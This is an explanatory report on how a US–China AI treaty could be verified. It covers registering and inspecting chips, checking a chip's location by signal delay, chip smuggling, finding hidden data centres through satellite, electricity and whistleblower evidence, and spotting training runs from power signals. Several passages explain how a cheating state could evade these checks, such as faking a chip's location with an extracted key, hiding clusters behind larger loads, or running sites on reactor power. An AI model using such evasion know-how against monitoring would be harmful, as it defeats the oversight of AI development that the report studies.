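Inspectors could start checking declarations with existing technology. MIRI suggests visits modelled on those under the START nuclear treaties, in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Checking the serial numbers of a random sample of a few hundred chips would probably expose a shortfall of 1 per cent, so inspectors would not have to read every one. The visits would have to come at short notice, and inspectors would have to prevent owners from showing the same chips at two sites, for example by sealing the racks or visiting both sites on the same day.

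### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading alternative to GPS, whose signals barely penetrate the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

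No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer.

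The method proves less when replies are slow. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route, so a chip at its declared location may seem to be hundreds of kilometres further away. Near a border, an error that large can prevent the test from showing which country the chip is in. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 think-tank paper that set out the idea, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export control.

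An export officer wants to know whether a chip is in China, but a treaty inspector would want to know whether a chip that is lawfully there is in the declared building. A landmark server inside the building could in principle be used to check this, since a reply within a tenth of a millisecond would put the chip within 15 km of it. The inspected party would have to accept the server, and the verifier would have to make sure that nobody moved it.

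The secret key is the weak point. MIRI warns that present chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or stolen. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University, therefore treats location checks as a source of leads for inspectors. It judges the combination of signal checks and physical inspections the most feasible method, but says its shortcomings have received too little attention.

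Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of its fuller system feasible but non-trivial. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

American law did not yet require any of this in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of verifying their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and signal checks. The chip industry association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the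 bill, says Nvidia representatives told him they could do it.

Negotiators were considering the Chip Security Act for the annual defence package, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two defects in the version that a House committee passed in March. Inspections would be "periodic" rather than random, so an owner could remove evidence beforehand, and the government would have up to a year to impose the first requirements.

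Nvidia has begun tracking the location of its chips before the law requires it. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates location from signal delay and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up about half a per cent of the world's AI compute.

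### How chips have gone missing

Export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip accounting. Since 2022 the United States has barred sales of the best AI chips to China, and smugglers have had a strong incentive to evade the rule. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China. In his written evidence, he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

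*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips Nvidia had shipped to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and that he gave evasive answers. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed still received chips from Nvidia's other customers. Huang says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

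The Megaspeed case shows why a register has to record every resale. Even with perfect records of its own sales, Nvidia could have lost track of the chips that reached Megaspeed through others. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

Trade statistics offer a way to estimate losses without the companies' help. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have less reason to deceive Chinese customs, which doesn't enforce American export rules. If the servers cost $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10²⁴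 FLOP in under nine hours. Some of the gap could come from ordinary errors in classifying goods, and these figures cover only one smuggling route. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities.

Nobody has a reliable total for AI chips smuggled into China. CSET calls the diversion indisputable but its volume unknown, and Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in server shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, still did not treat unauthorised exports of them to China as a crime in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

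Some evasion involves using chips remotely rather than moving them. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would all pass a location check. In November the US government barred Chinese customers from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, and began to require licences for exports to Indonesia, Brazil and the three countries Scott mentioned.

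Export controls also make it harder for any later treaty to register every chip. Chinese owners of smuggled chips would have to declare them, which would mean admitting that they had evaded American law and identifying their suppliers. Unless the treaty included an amnesty, many would probably not declare their chips, and the register would be incomplete from the start.

### Why China's own chips are harder to count

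The count described so far depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, which publish accounts and ship goods across borders. China is building a supply chain whose companies publish less and in which fewer goods cross borders. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. No foreign customs office records chips that are made, packaged and installed in one country. Epoch's split by country relies on customs records and on nearly all advanced chips passing through Taiwan for packaging, so it is weakest for chips that never leave China.

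Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips a factory makes, but the estimate depends heavily on the share of processors on each wafer that work. In an invented example, a plant puts 5,000 wafers a month through its AI production line, with 60 processors on each. If 30 per cent of the processors work, it makes 90,000 a month, and if 60 per cent work, it makes 180,000. Over a year the two estimates differ by more than a million chips. Each chip would be weaker than Nvidia's best, but the uncertainty would still be far larger than the smuggling through Malaysia.

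China still buys foreign lithography machines, and sales records for these imports narrow the range a little. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would ban sales of the most advanced ASML machines that China can still buy. The ban would slow the growth of Chinese chip production but also push China towards domestic machines, which foreigners could not count from sales records.

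Front companies can make even the Taiwanese figures misleading. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through such companies. If so, TSMC would have known how many chips it made but not that they were for Huawei.

Large data centres also provide evidence of how many chips exist. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An estimate for one site is little help in working out how many Ascend chips are in smaller buildings or in storage.

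A treaty would therefore need inspectors at the Chinese fabrication and packaging plants to count chips as they leave, much as the IAEA measures nuclear material at enrichment plants. In return, China would probably insist on its own inspectors at the packaging plants in Taiwan, because it has little reason to trust production figures from TSMC and Nvidia, over which Washington has far more influence than Beijing. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so even the terms of the inspectors' entry would cause a diplomatic dispute.

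## Finding undeclared data centres and secret projects

Anyone who trains a model on unregistered chips needs a building, electricity, cooling and staff. All of these leave evidence, and how much depends mostly on the size of the site. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts (MW), about as much as 117,000 American homes. A thousand chips need 1.4 MW, which would be a normal load for a large hospital.

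### Satellite and heat images

Analysts recognise a data centre in a satellite image mainly by its cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how this evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller.

| H100s at one site | Power with cooling | What an image would show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A large industrial site with rows of cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building beside them |
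| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 140 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so several large towers beside such a small building would attract attention. A hundred chips need only the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

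Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. The evidence is one experiment, in which an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the experiment. Koopmanschap and Barten say a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were trying to conceal them.

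Infrared images show heat, which is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes these images as particularly promising, but notes that a state could build underground or disperse the heat. Heat also doesn't prove that a building is a data centre. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, has combined infrared images with ordinary ones to look for secret nuclear sites, and reports that no automatic method can yet tell whether such a site is making weapons. Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace.

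### What open-source trackers have found

Epoch AI runs the best-known public search for AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers look for candidates in news reports and satellite images, then study permits and company disclosures. They estimate a site's total power by measuring its chillers and cooling towers, and this total is typically about 1.3 times what the computing equipment uses, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation, which usually leaves time to spot one before it opens, unless the owner converts an existing building.

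Estimating computing capacity from power is less certain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry from September 2026, lists one site with 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by late 2028. Computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold while power grew 1.7-fold, because Google would install more efficient chips. An analyst who knew only the power of a secret site could therefore misjudge its capacity severalfold. Epoch AI also marks the site's likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

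The tracker is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that its sites held 15 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. By July 2026 the share was about 27 per cent. The tracker concentrates on the biggest sites, and Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Other public directories vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

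Military sites are even harder to find. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's compute from the known uses of AI there, and attributes 45,000 H100-equivalents to surveillance, industrial and military-related work. The author is less confident in this number than in any other in the estimate, because military use leaves "essentially no public trace". Most of the sites that trackers have found belong to companies that announced them, so the trackers' success is weak evidence that anyone could find a secret site.

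### Electricity and gas records

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellite images can. Most businesses use far more power by day than at night, but a training cluster's use is nearly constant. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates how visible 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, would be to an American utility. The cluster would draw about 26 kW, or 20 times as much as an average home. Only 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. In a sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kW, fewer than 1 per cent had a load as steady as a cluster's. A cluster with its own meter would therefore be easy to identify.

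A utility can also find loads that bypass the meters. The power entering a line should equal the total recorded by customers' meters plus small losses, so an unexplained difference suggests a hidden load. Parshall tested this on measurements from the California Institute of Technology campus. After he subtracted the known loads, the remaining power fluctuated by 3.6 to 5.3 kW. A cluster switching on would cause a jump of 26 kW, five to seven times as large.

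Utilities have already used this method on loads of about the same size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The provincial power company located sites by comparing readings from about 9,000 devices, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This is encouraging, but the growers had no government helping them hide.

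A cluster that shares a meter with a larger business is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the cluster would go unnoticed if the host's load were at least five times the cluster's. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips this way, fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048, and about fifty could hide 20,000. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of possible hosts. If *k* clusters are hidden among *N* possible hosts, *n* visits have a chance of about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ of finding at least one.

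Suppose a developer could link such clusters into one training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take 131 clusters, and inspectors would need to make about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in that time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 13 clusters, so inspectors would need to make 24,000 visits a year for the same chance, almost as many as the 30,000 that America's workplace safety agency makes. If the developer also used hosts much larger than necessary, inspectors would need to make 40,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook a cluster during a visit.

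They also assume that the verifier can trust the electricity data. Under a treaty between rivals, the data would come from utilities that the inspected government could control, and spies would have to obtain independent readings. A constant load also has many innocent explanations at larger scales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock.

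A party could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but most generators need a steady supply of fuel. A gas plant producing 140 MW at 40 per cent efficiency burns roughly 800,000 cubic metres of gas a day, which would show up in a pipeline operator's records. But nuclear reactors can run for years without refuelling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military might be able to power a large site secretly.

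### Permits, purchases and payments

Building a data centre also creates paperwork. Construction permits can describe the planned power supply and cooling, and customs records show equipment arriving. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that exceed the needs of a region's declared sites. They also suggest that banks report unusual purchases, as they already do when they suspect money laundering. In the early 2010s, one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a permanent system of this kind to detect preparations for large training runs.

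Commercial records have so far revealed only part of the trade in smuggled chips. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 340 H100-equivalents at $40,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so these shipments account for about a thousandth of the low end of that range. A government project could leave fewer records than the smugglers, especially if it used domestically made chips.

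### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A large project depends on people, any of whom might reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of six separate layers of verification, with satellite images only as a supplement. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because these need no new technology. It is unclear how well the programmes would work, since that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are.

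A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. In an invented example, if 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. With 50 people, it is 5 per cent. A project that used AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people and so have fewer potential informants.

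*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes secure and anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues report that three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A secret state project would pay no fine, so the treaty's other parties would have to fund the rewards. Asylum may matter more than money to someone whose government could punish their relatives.

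A whistleblower may be unable to reach the channel, because a government can isolate its staff and watch their communications. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff. Inspectors would first have to know whom to interview, and well-known researchers are the easiest to identify. If inspectors could no longer find one of them, that would also be a clue to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

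Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, and Scher suggests they look for chip rentals and hiring in financial records. Public sources give little idea of how small a project the agencies could find. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will fill the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. Intelligence is also hard to use as evidence in a dispute because publishing it can expose the source and other countries cannot easily check it. A treaty could at least protect the collection of evidence. Arms control agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites.

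### The record of hidden weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes provide a test of these methods, though only the known cases can be counted.

| Case | What outsiders believed | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Underestimated the programme's scale until 1989 | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment, 1980s | Missed most of it until 1991 | Inspections followed a military defeat |
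| Syrian nuclear reactor | Identified it in 2007, about six years after construction began | Intelligence agencies obtained photographs from inside |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | First heard of it publicly in 2002, during construction | An opposition group announced it |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea | Suspected a secret nuclear site in 1998 | American visitors found empty tunnels in 1999 |
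| Iraqi weapons programmes, 2003 | Alleged active programmes that did not exist | Searches followed an invasion |

People supplied much of the decisive evidence. Satellite images showed the Syrian building but not the reactor inside. Informants were also partly responsible for the worst mistake, when American officials relied before the 2003 war on an Iraqi defector who had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories. Large rewards for whistleblowers could encourage more false accounts. At Kumchang-ri, a negotiated visit resolved suspicions about the site without a war, which is the strongest argument for including challenge inspections in an AI treaty.

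Inspectors can also miss undeclared work at a place they visit regularly. Some of Iraq's secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a declared site that the IAEA was visiting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that an owner could keep undeclared chips in a declared data centre, in rooms that supposedly contain none. It recommends checking the building against its plans and using cameras to record what leaves during an inspection.

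Negotiators who could not agree on intrusive checks have sometimes narrowed the rule instead. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests for this reason, according to War on the Rocks. A similar compromise for AI might ban only undeclared sites above 10 MW, which satellites can probably find. But a site just below that limit could run about 7,000 H100s and reach the draft agreement's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in four days.

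Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. It may also take much less time. Syria's reactor was still unfinished after six years, while a secret AI project that already had its chips could train a frontier model in weeks.

### How large a secret project could be and how long it would need

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power China could hide under Plan A, the group's scenario for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. If both governments act competently and China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, the group is 80 per cent confident that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group's members had different intuitions about this and say they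 remain very uncertain. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the monitoring in the draft agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten use sales figures to derive a rough upper bound. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million untraced. The table converts these estimates into power and the time needed for a frontier training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a world total of 44 million H100-equivalents.

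| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Power | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI team member, low | 10,000 | 14 MW | 6 months |
| AI Futures Project, low | 44,000 | 62 MW | 6 weeks |
| MIRI team member, high | 500,000 | 700 MW | 4 days |
| AI Futures Project, high | 620,000 | 870 MW | 3 days |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, upper bound | 1 million | 1,400 MW | under 2 days |

The training times assume that all the chips can run together at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Each of these projects would exceed the 10 MW threshold for satellite detection if it used a single site. Their owners would therefore have a strong reason to spread the chips across several sites, which makes training harder.

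Parshall sets a two-year target for detection because nobody would start a longer training run. Someone who started later, with better chips, better algorithms and more money, would finish first. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃) years, where the three terms are the continuous growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a treaty held annual growth to 6, 50 and 3 per cent respectively, the rates would add up to 0.49 and the longest run would last about two years. At today's growth rates, it would last four and a half months. These figures are upper limits, and most of the projects in the table would need much less time.

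One training run would not necessarily give the cheater a lead. In one version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has 200 million, and progresses slowly because it has so little compute. The group lets declared compute keep growing partly to preserve this advantage over secret projects, and restricts research on algorithms, whose results a secret project could copy. Under the draft agreement's much stricter cap, even a project with 44,000 chips could in six weeks perform a run sixty times larger than any lawful one. A strict cap therefore makes it more important to find small projects.

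### Combining the chances of detection

Suppose each year satellites and power records have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, intelligence agencies have a 30 per cent chance, and whistleblowers have a 20 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that the project escapes all three in a given year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392. The verifier therefore has about a 61 per cent chance of finding it within one year and a 1 − 0.392² ≈ 85 per cent chance within two. The three starting percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

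Shared blind spots lower the overall chance of detection. For example, a small, isolated project on a military base might have few employees, little visible equipment and its own power supply, so all three methods would fail for related reasons. Suppose that 30 per cent of secret projects are of this kind and nobody would ever find them. For the methods' average success rates to stay the same, their yearly chances of detecting the other projects must be about 43, 43 and 29 per cent. The overall chance of detection is then 54 per cent after one year and 66 per cent after two, and it can never exceed 70 per cent.

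Whether such a chance would deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain. In the model that Parshall uses, a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty).

If a government's gain from a successful secret project equals the penalty for being caught, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the verifier needs a 90 per cent chance. A verifier limited to 70 per cent could deter only governments whose gain would be less than about 2.3 times the penalty.

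MIRI's governance team has replied to the objection that China or another state would sign an agreement and then cheat. It accepts that some chips and research would escape notice, but expects the combination of methods to keep any secret project small. Penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of data centres would discourage governments from trying. The team argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and spend billions on improving them, so the main obstacle is political will. One member also discusses a supervised "shadow" project, which would use only as many chips as a cheater might have, to learn how far the cheater could get. He is undecided because the project would itself do the dangerous research.

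In terms of Parshall's formula, the reply depends on cheating carrying a large penalty and bringing a small gain. The gain is small only for a government that expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable. A government that thought it could control superintelligence might see a decisive military advantage in cheating, and would have less reason to accept the intrusive inspections that MIRI's team relies on.

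## Telling training from other work by power and other physical signals

An inspector who has counted the chips in a declared data centre still has to find out what they are doing, and their electricity use is one clue. A meter on a supply cable reveals no code, weights or customer data, so it is less intrusive than inspecting records, tapping the network or repeating computations. Four studies published in 2026 tested how well power and related signals distinguish training from other work.

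### Why training and inference draw power differently

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model. Each chip processes its share of a batch, then all of them pause to exchange results before the next batch begins. The chips draw much more power while computing than while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to cope with these swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The cycle often takes about a second, so the power rises and falls at roughly 1 hertz (Hz).

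Chips doing inference have no such common cycle. A chip reads a user's prompt (prefill), generates the answer token by token (decode), which takes less power than prefill, and idles when there are no requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models inference power as movement between these three states as traffic changes. Because requests arrive at different times, the fluctuations of different chips partly cancel out. The total power of 10,000 chips fluctuates only about 100 times as much as one chip's (the square root of 10,000) if they fluctuate independently, compared with 10,000 times as much if they fluctuate in step.

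These cycles are visible from the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion, which at first mistook a data-centre workload cycle of about 0.4 Hz for a stability problem.

Large swings in power draw can damage power equipment, so operators have good reason to smooth them. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, report that smoothing eliminated the training pulses at a Meta data centre with 83,000 chips and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. Southern Company, a utility, limits swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. A meter at the facility's grid connection may therefore show no training cycle even if the operator is honest. A treaty would have to specify where the meter goes and what smoothing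 operators may use.

### From a meter reading to an alarm

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) covers every step from metering a facility's power to deciding whether a large training run is under way. The null hypothesis, which the verifier keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough, is that the facility is running its declared workload, which is mostly inference with a few small training jobs in the background. The alternative is that one large training run has replaced the inference.

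In the standard set-up, the meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes. A program divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then calculates each frequency's contrast, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the median strength in that frame. A training cycle shows up as a frequency with high contrast in frame after frame.

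The cycle of a real run drifts, for example when chips overheat or network links become congested. The program therefore searches for the best path through the frames. It adds up the contrast along the path and subtracts one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency:

score = (total contrast − number of steps) / number of frames.

A training cycle still scores high when its frequency drifts, because the path can follow it. Inference scores lower because no single path stays on strong frequencies for long. The researchers simulated many traces under the null hypothesis and set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1 per cent of them exceeded. One inference trace scored 0.73 and raised no alarm.

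With this threshold, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of perfectly regular runs but only 23 per cent of those whose frequency drifted by about 0.4 Hz. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. If a reading averages over a whole second, the high and low phases of a one-second cycle cancel out. Utility meters that record every 15 minutes are too slow.

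### Simulated facilities and real chips

All the facility results come from simulated traces. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training using a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which power drops by about 30 per cent during communication. The drop in the *EasyRider* example is 80 per cent, so real training might be easier to detect than the simulated training. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. If real inference is more regular than in their model, the actual false alarm rate will be higher than 1 per cent.

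Facility measurements are scarce because operators treat them as proprietary. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power of H100s every tenth of a second, but had to use a model to scale the results to a whole data centre. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres respond to grid disturbances and found no model of a specific facility that had correctly predicted an independent, measured disturbance. Predicting disturbances is a different problem from detecting training, but this finding is a reason not to rely on a simulated facility.

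The other three studies measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. The current is a side channel, a physical effect that, like heat or magnetic radiation, reveals something about a computation. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From each trace they calculated 30 summary numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how often the chip went idle. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classified the trace as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on language models it had not been trained on.

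The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's weights, which happens because memory speed limits this step. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the researchers kept only one reading in 256. A much cheaper instrument than theirs might therefore be good enough.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured the current to one H200, over 23.4 hours, but to test whether the chip was doing its declared work. A detection program learned only from recordings of permitted work (prefill, decode and idling). It scored each five-second window by how much it differed from those recordings, and flagged windows that scored above a threshold, which was set so that 5 per cent of a separate set of permitted recordings exceeded it. An alarm required flags on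 three of five consecutive windows. The program detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, or readings from the chip's own sensors. Nvidia chips already report power, temperature, memory use and six other quantities, and the researchers read all nine once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together, and calculated 166 features for each 30-second window. Energy is one useful clue, because training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and the pattern over time is another. One measure of how chips use their memory does not cleanly separate training from other work, because 35 per cent of the non-training set-ups tested fell within the range typical of training.

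| Study | What it tested | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility, 200 five-minute traces of each kind | At least 96% | 1% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, 930 traces | 94–100% | 3% of all traces misclassified |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% | 0.6% during decode, 0.1% when idle |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry from up to eight chips, 1,404 runs | 98.9% | 3.1% |

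None of these percentages carries over from one chip to a facility. A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so its power shows little of the cycle used to identify training at a facility's meter. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the cycle changed its power by only about 0.4 per cent. Conversely, the brief dips that identify training on one chip may be invisible in the combined power of thousands. The largest group measured was eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

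### A 1 per cent false alarm rate in practice

A verifier that watches 17 facilities around the clock and checks each five-minute window makes 4,896 checks a day. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would get about 50 alarms a day even if nobody were cheating. At the telemetry study's rate of 3.1 per cent, it would get about 150.

Now suppose that 10 of the 5,000 checks cover hidden training and the test detects 96 per cent of it. The verifier gets about 10 real alarms and 50 false ones, so only one alarm in six is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

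*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of checks that cover a violation, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. When violations are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, even with a good test. This is the base-rate problem.

Watching every chip separately makes the problem much worse. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the same rate on 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 alarms a day. The chip was busy for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so a busy chip could raise several alarms an hour.

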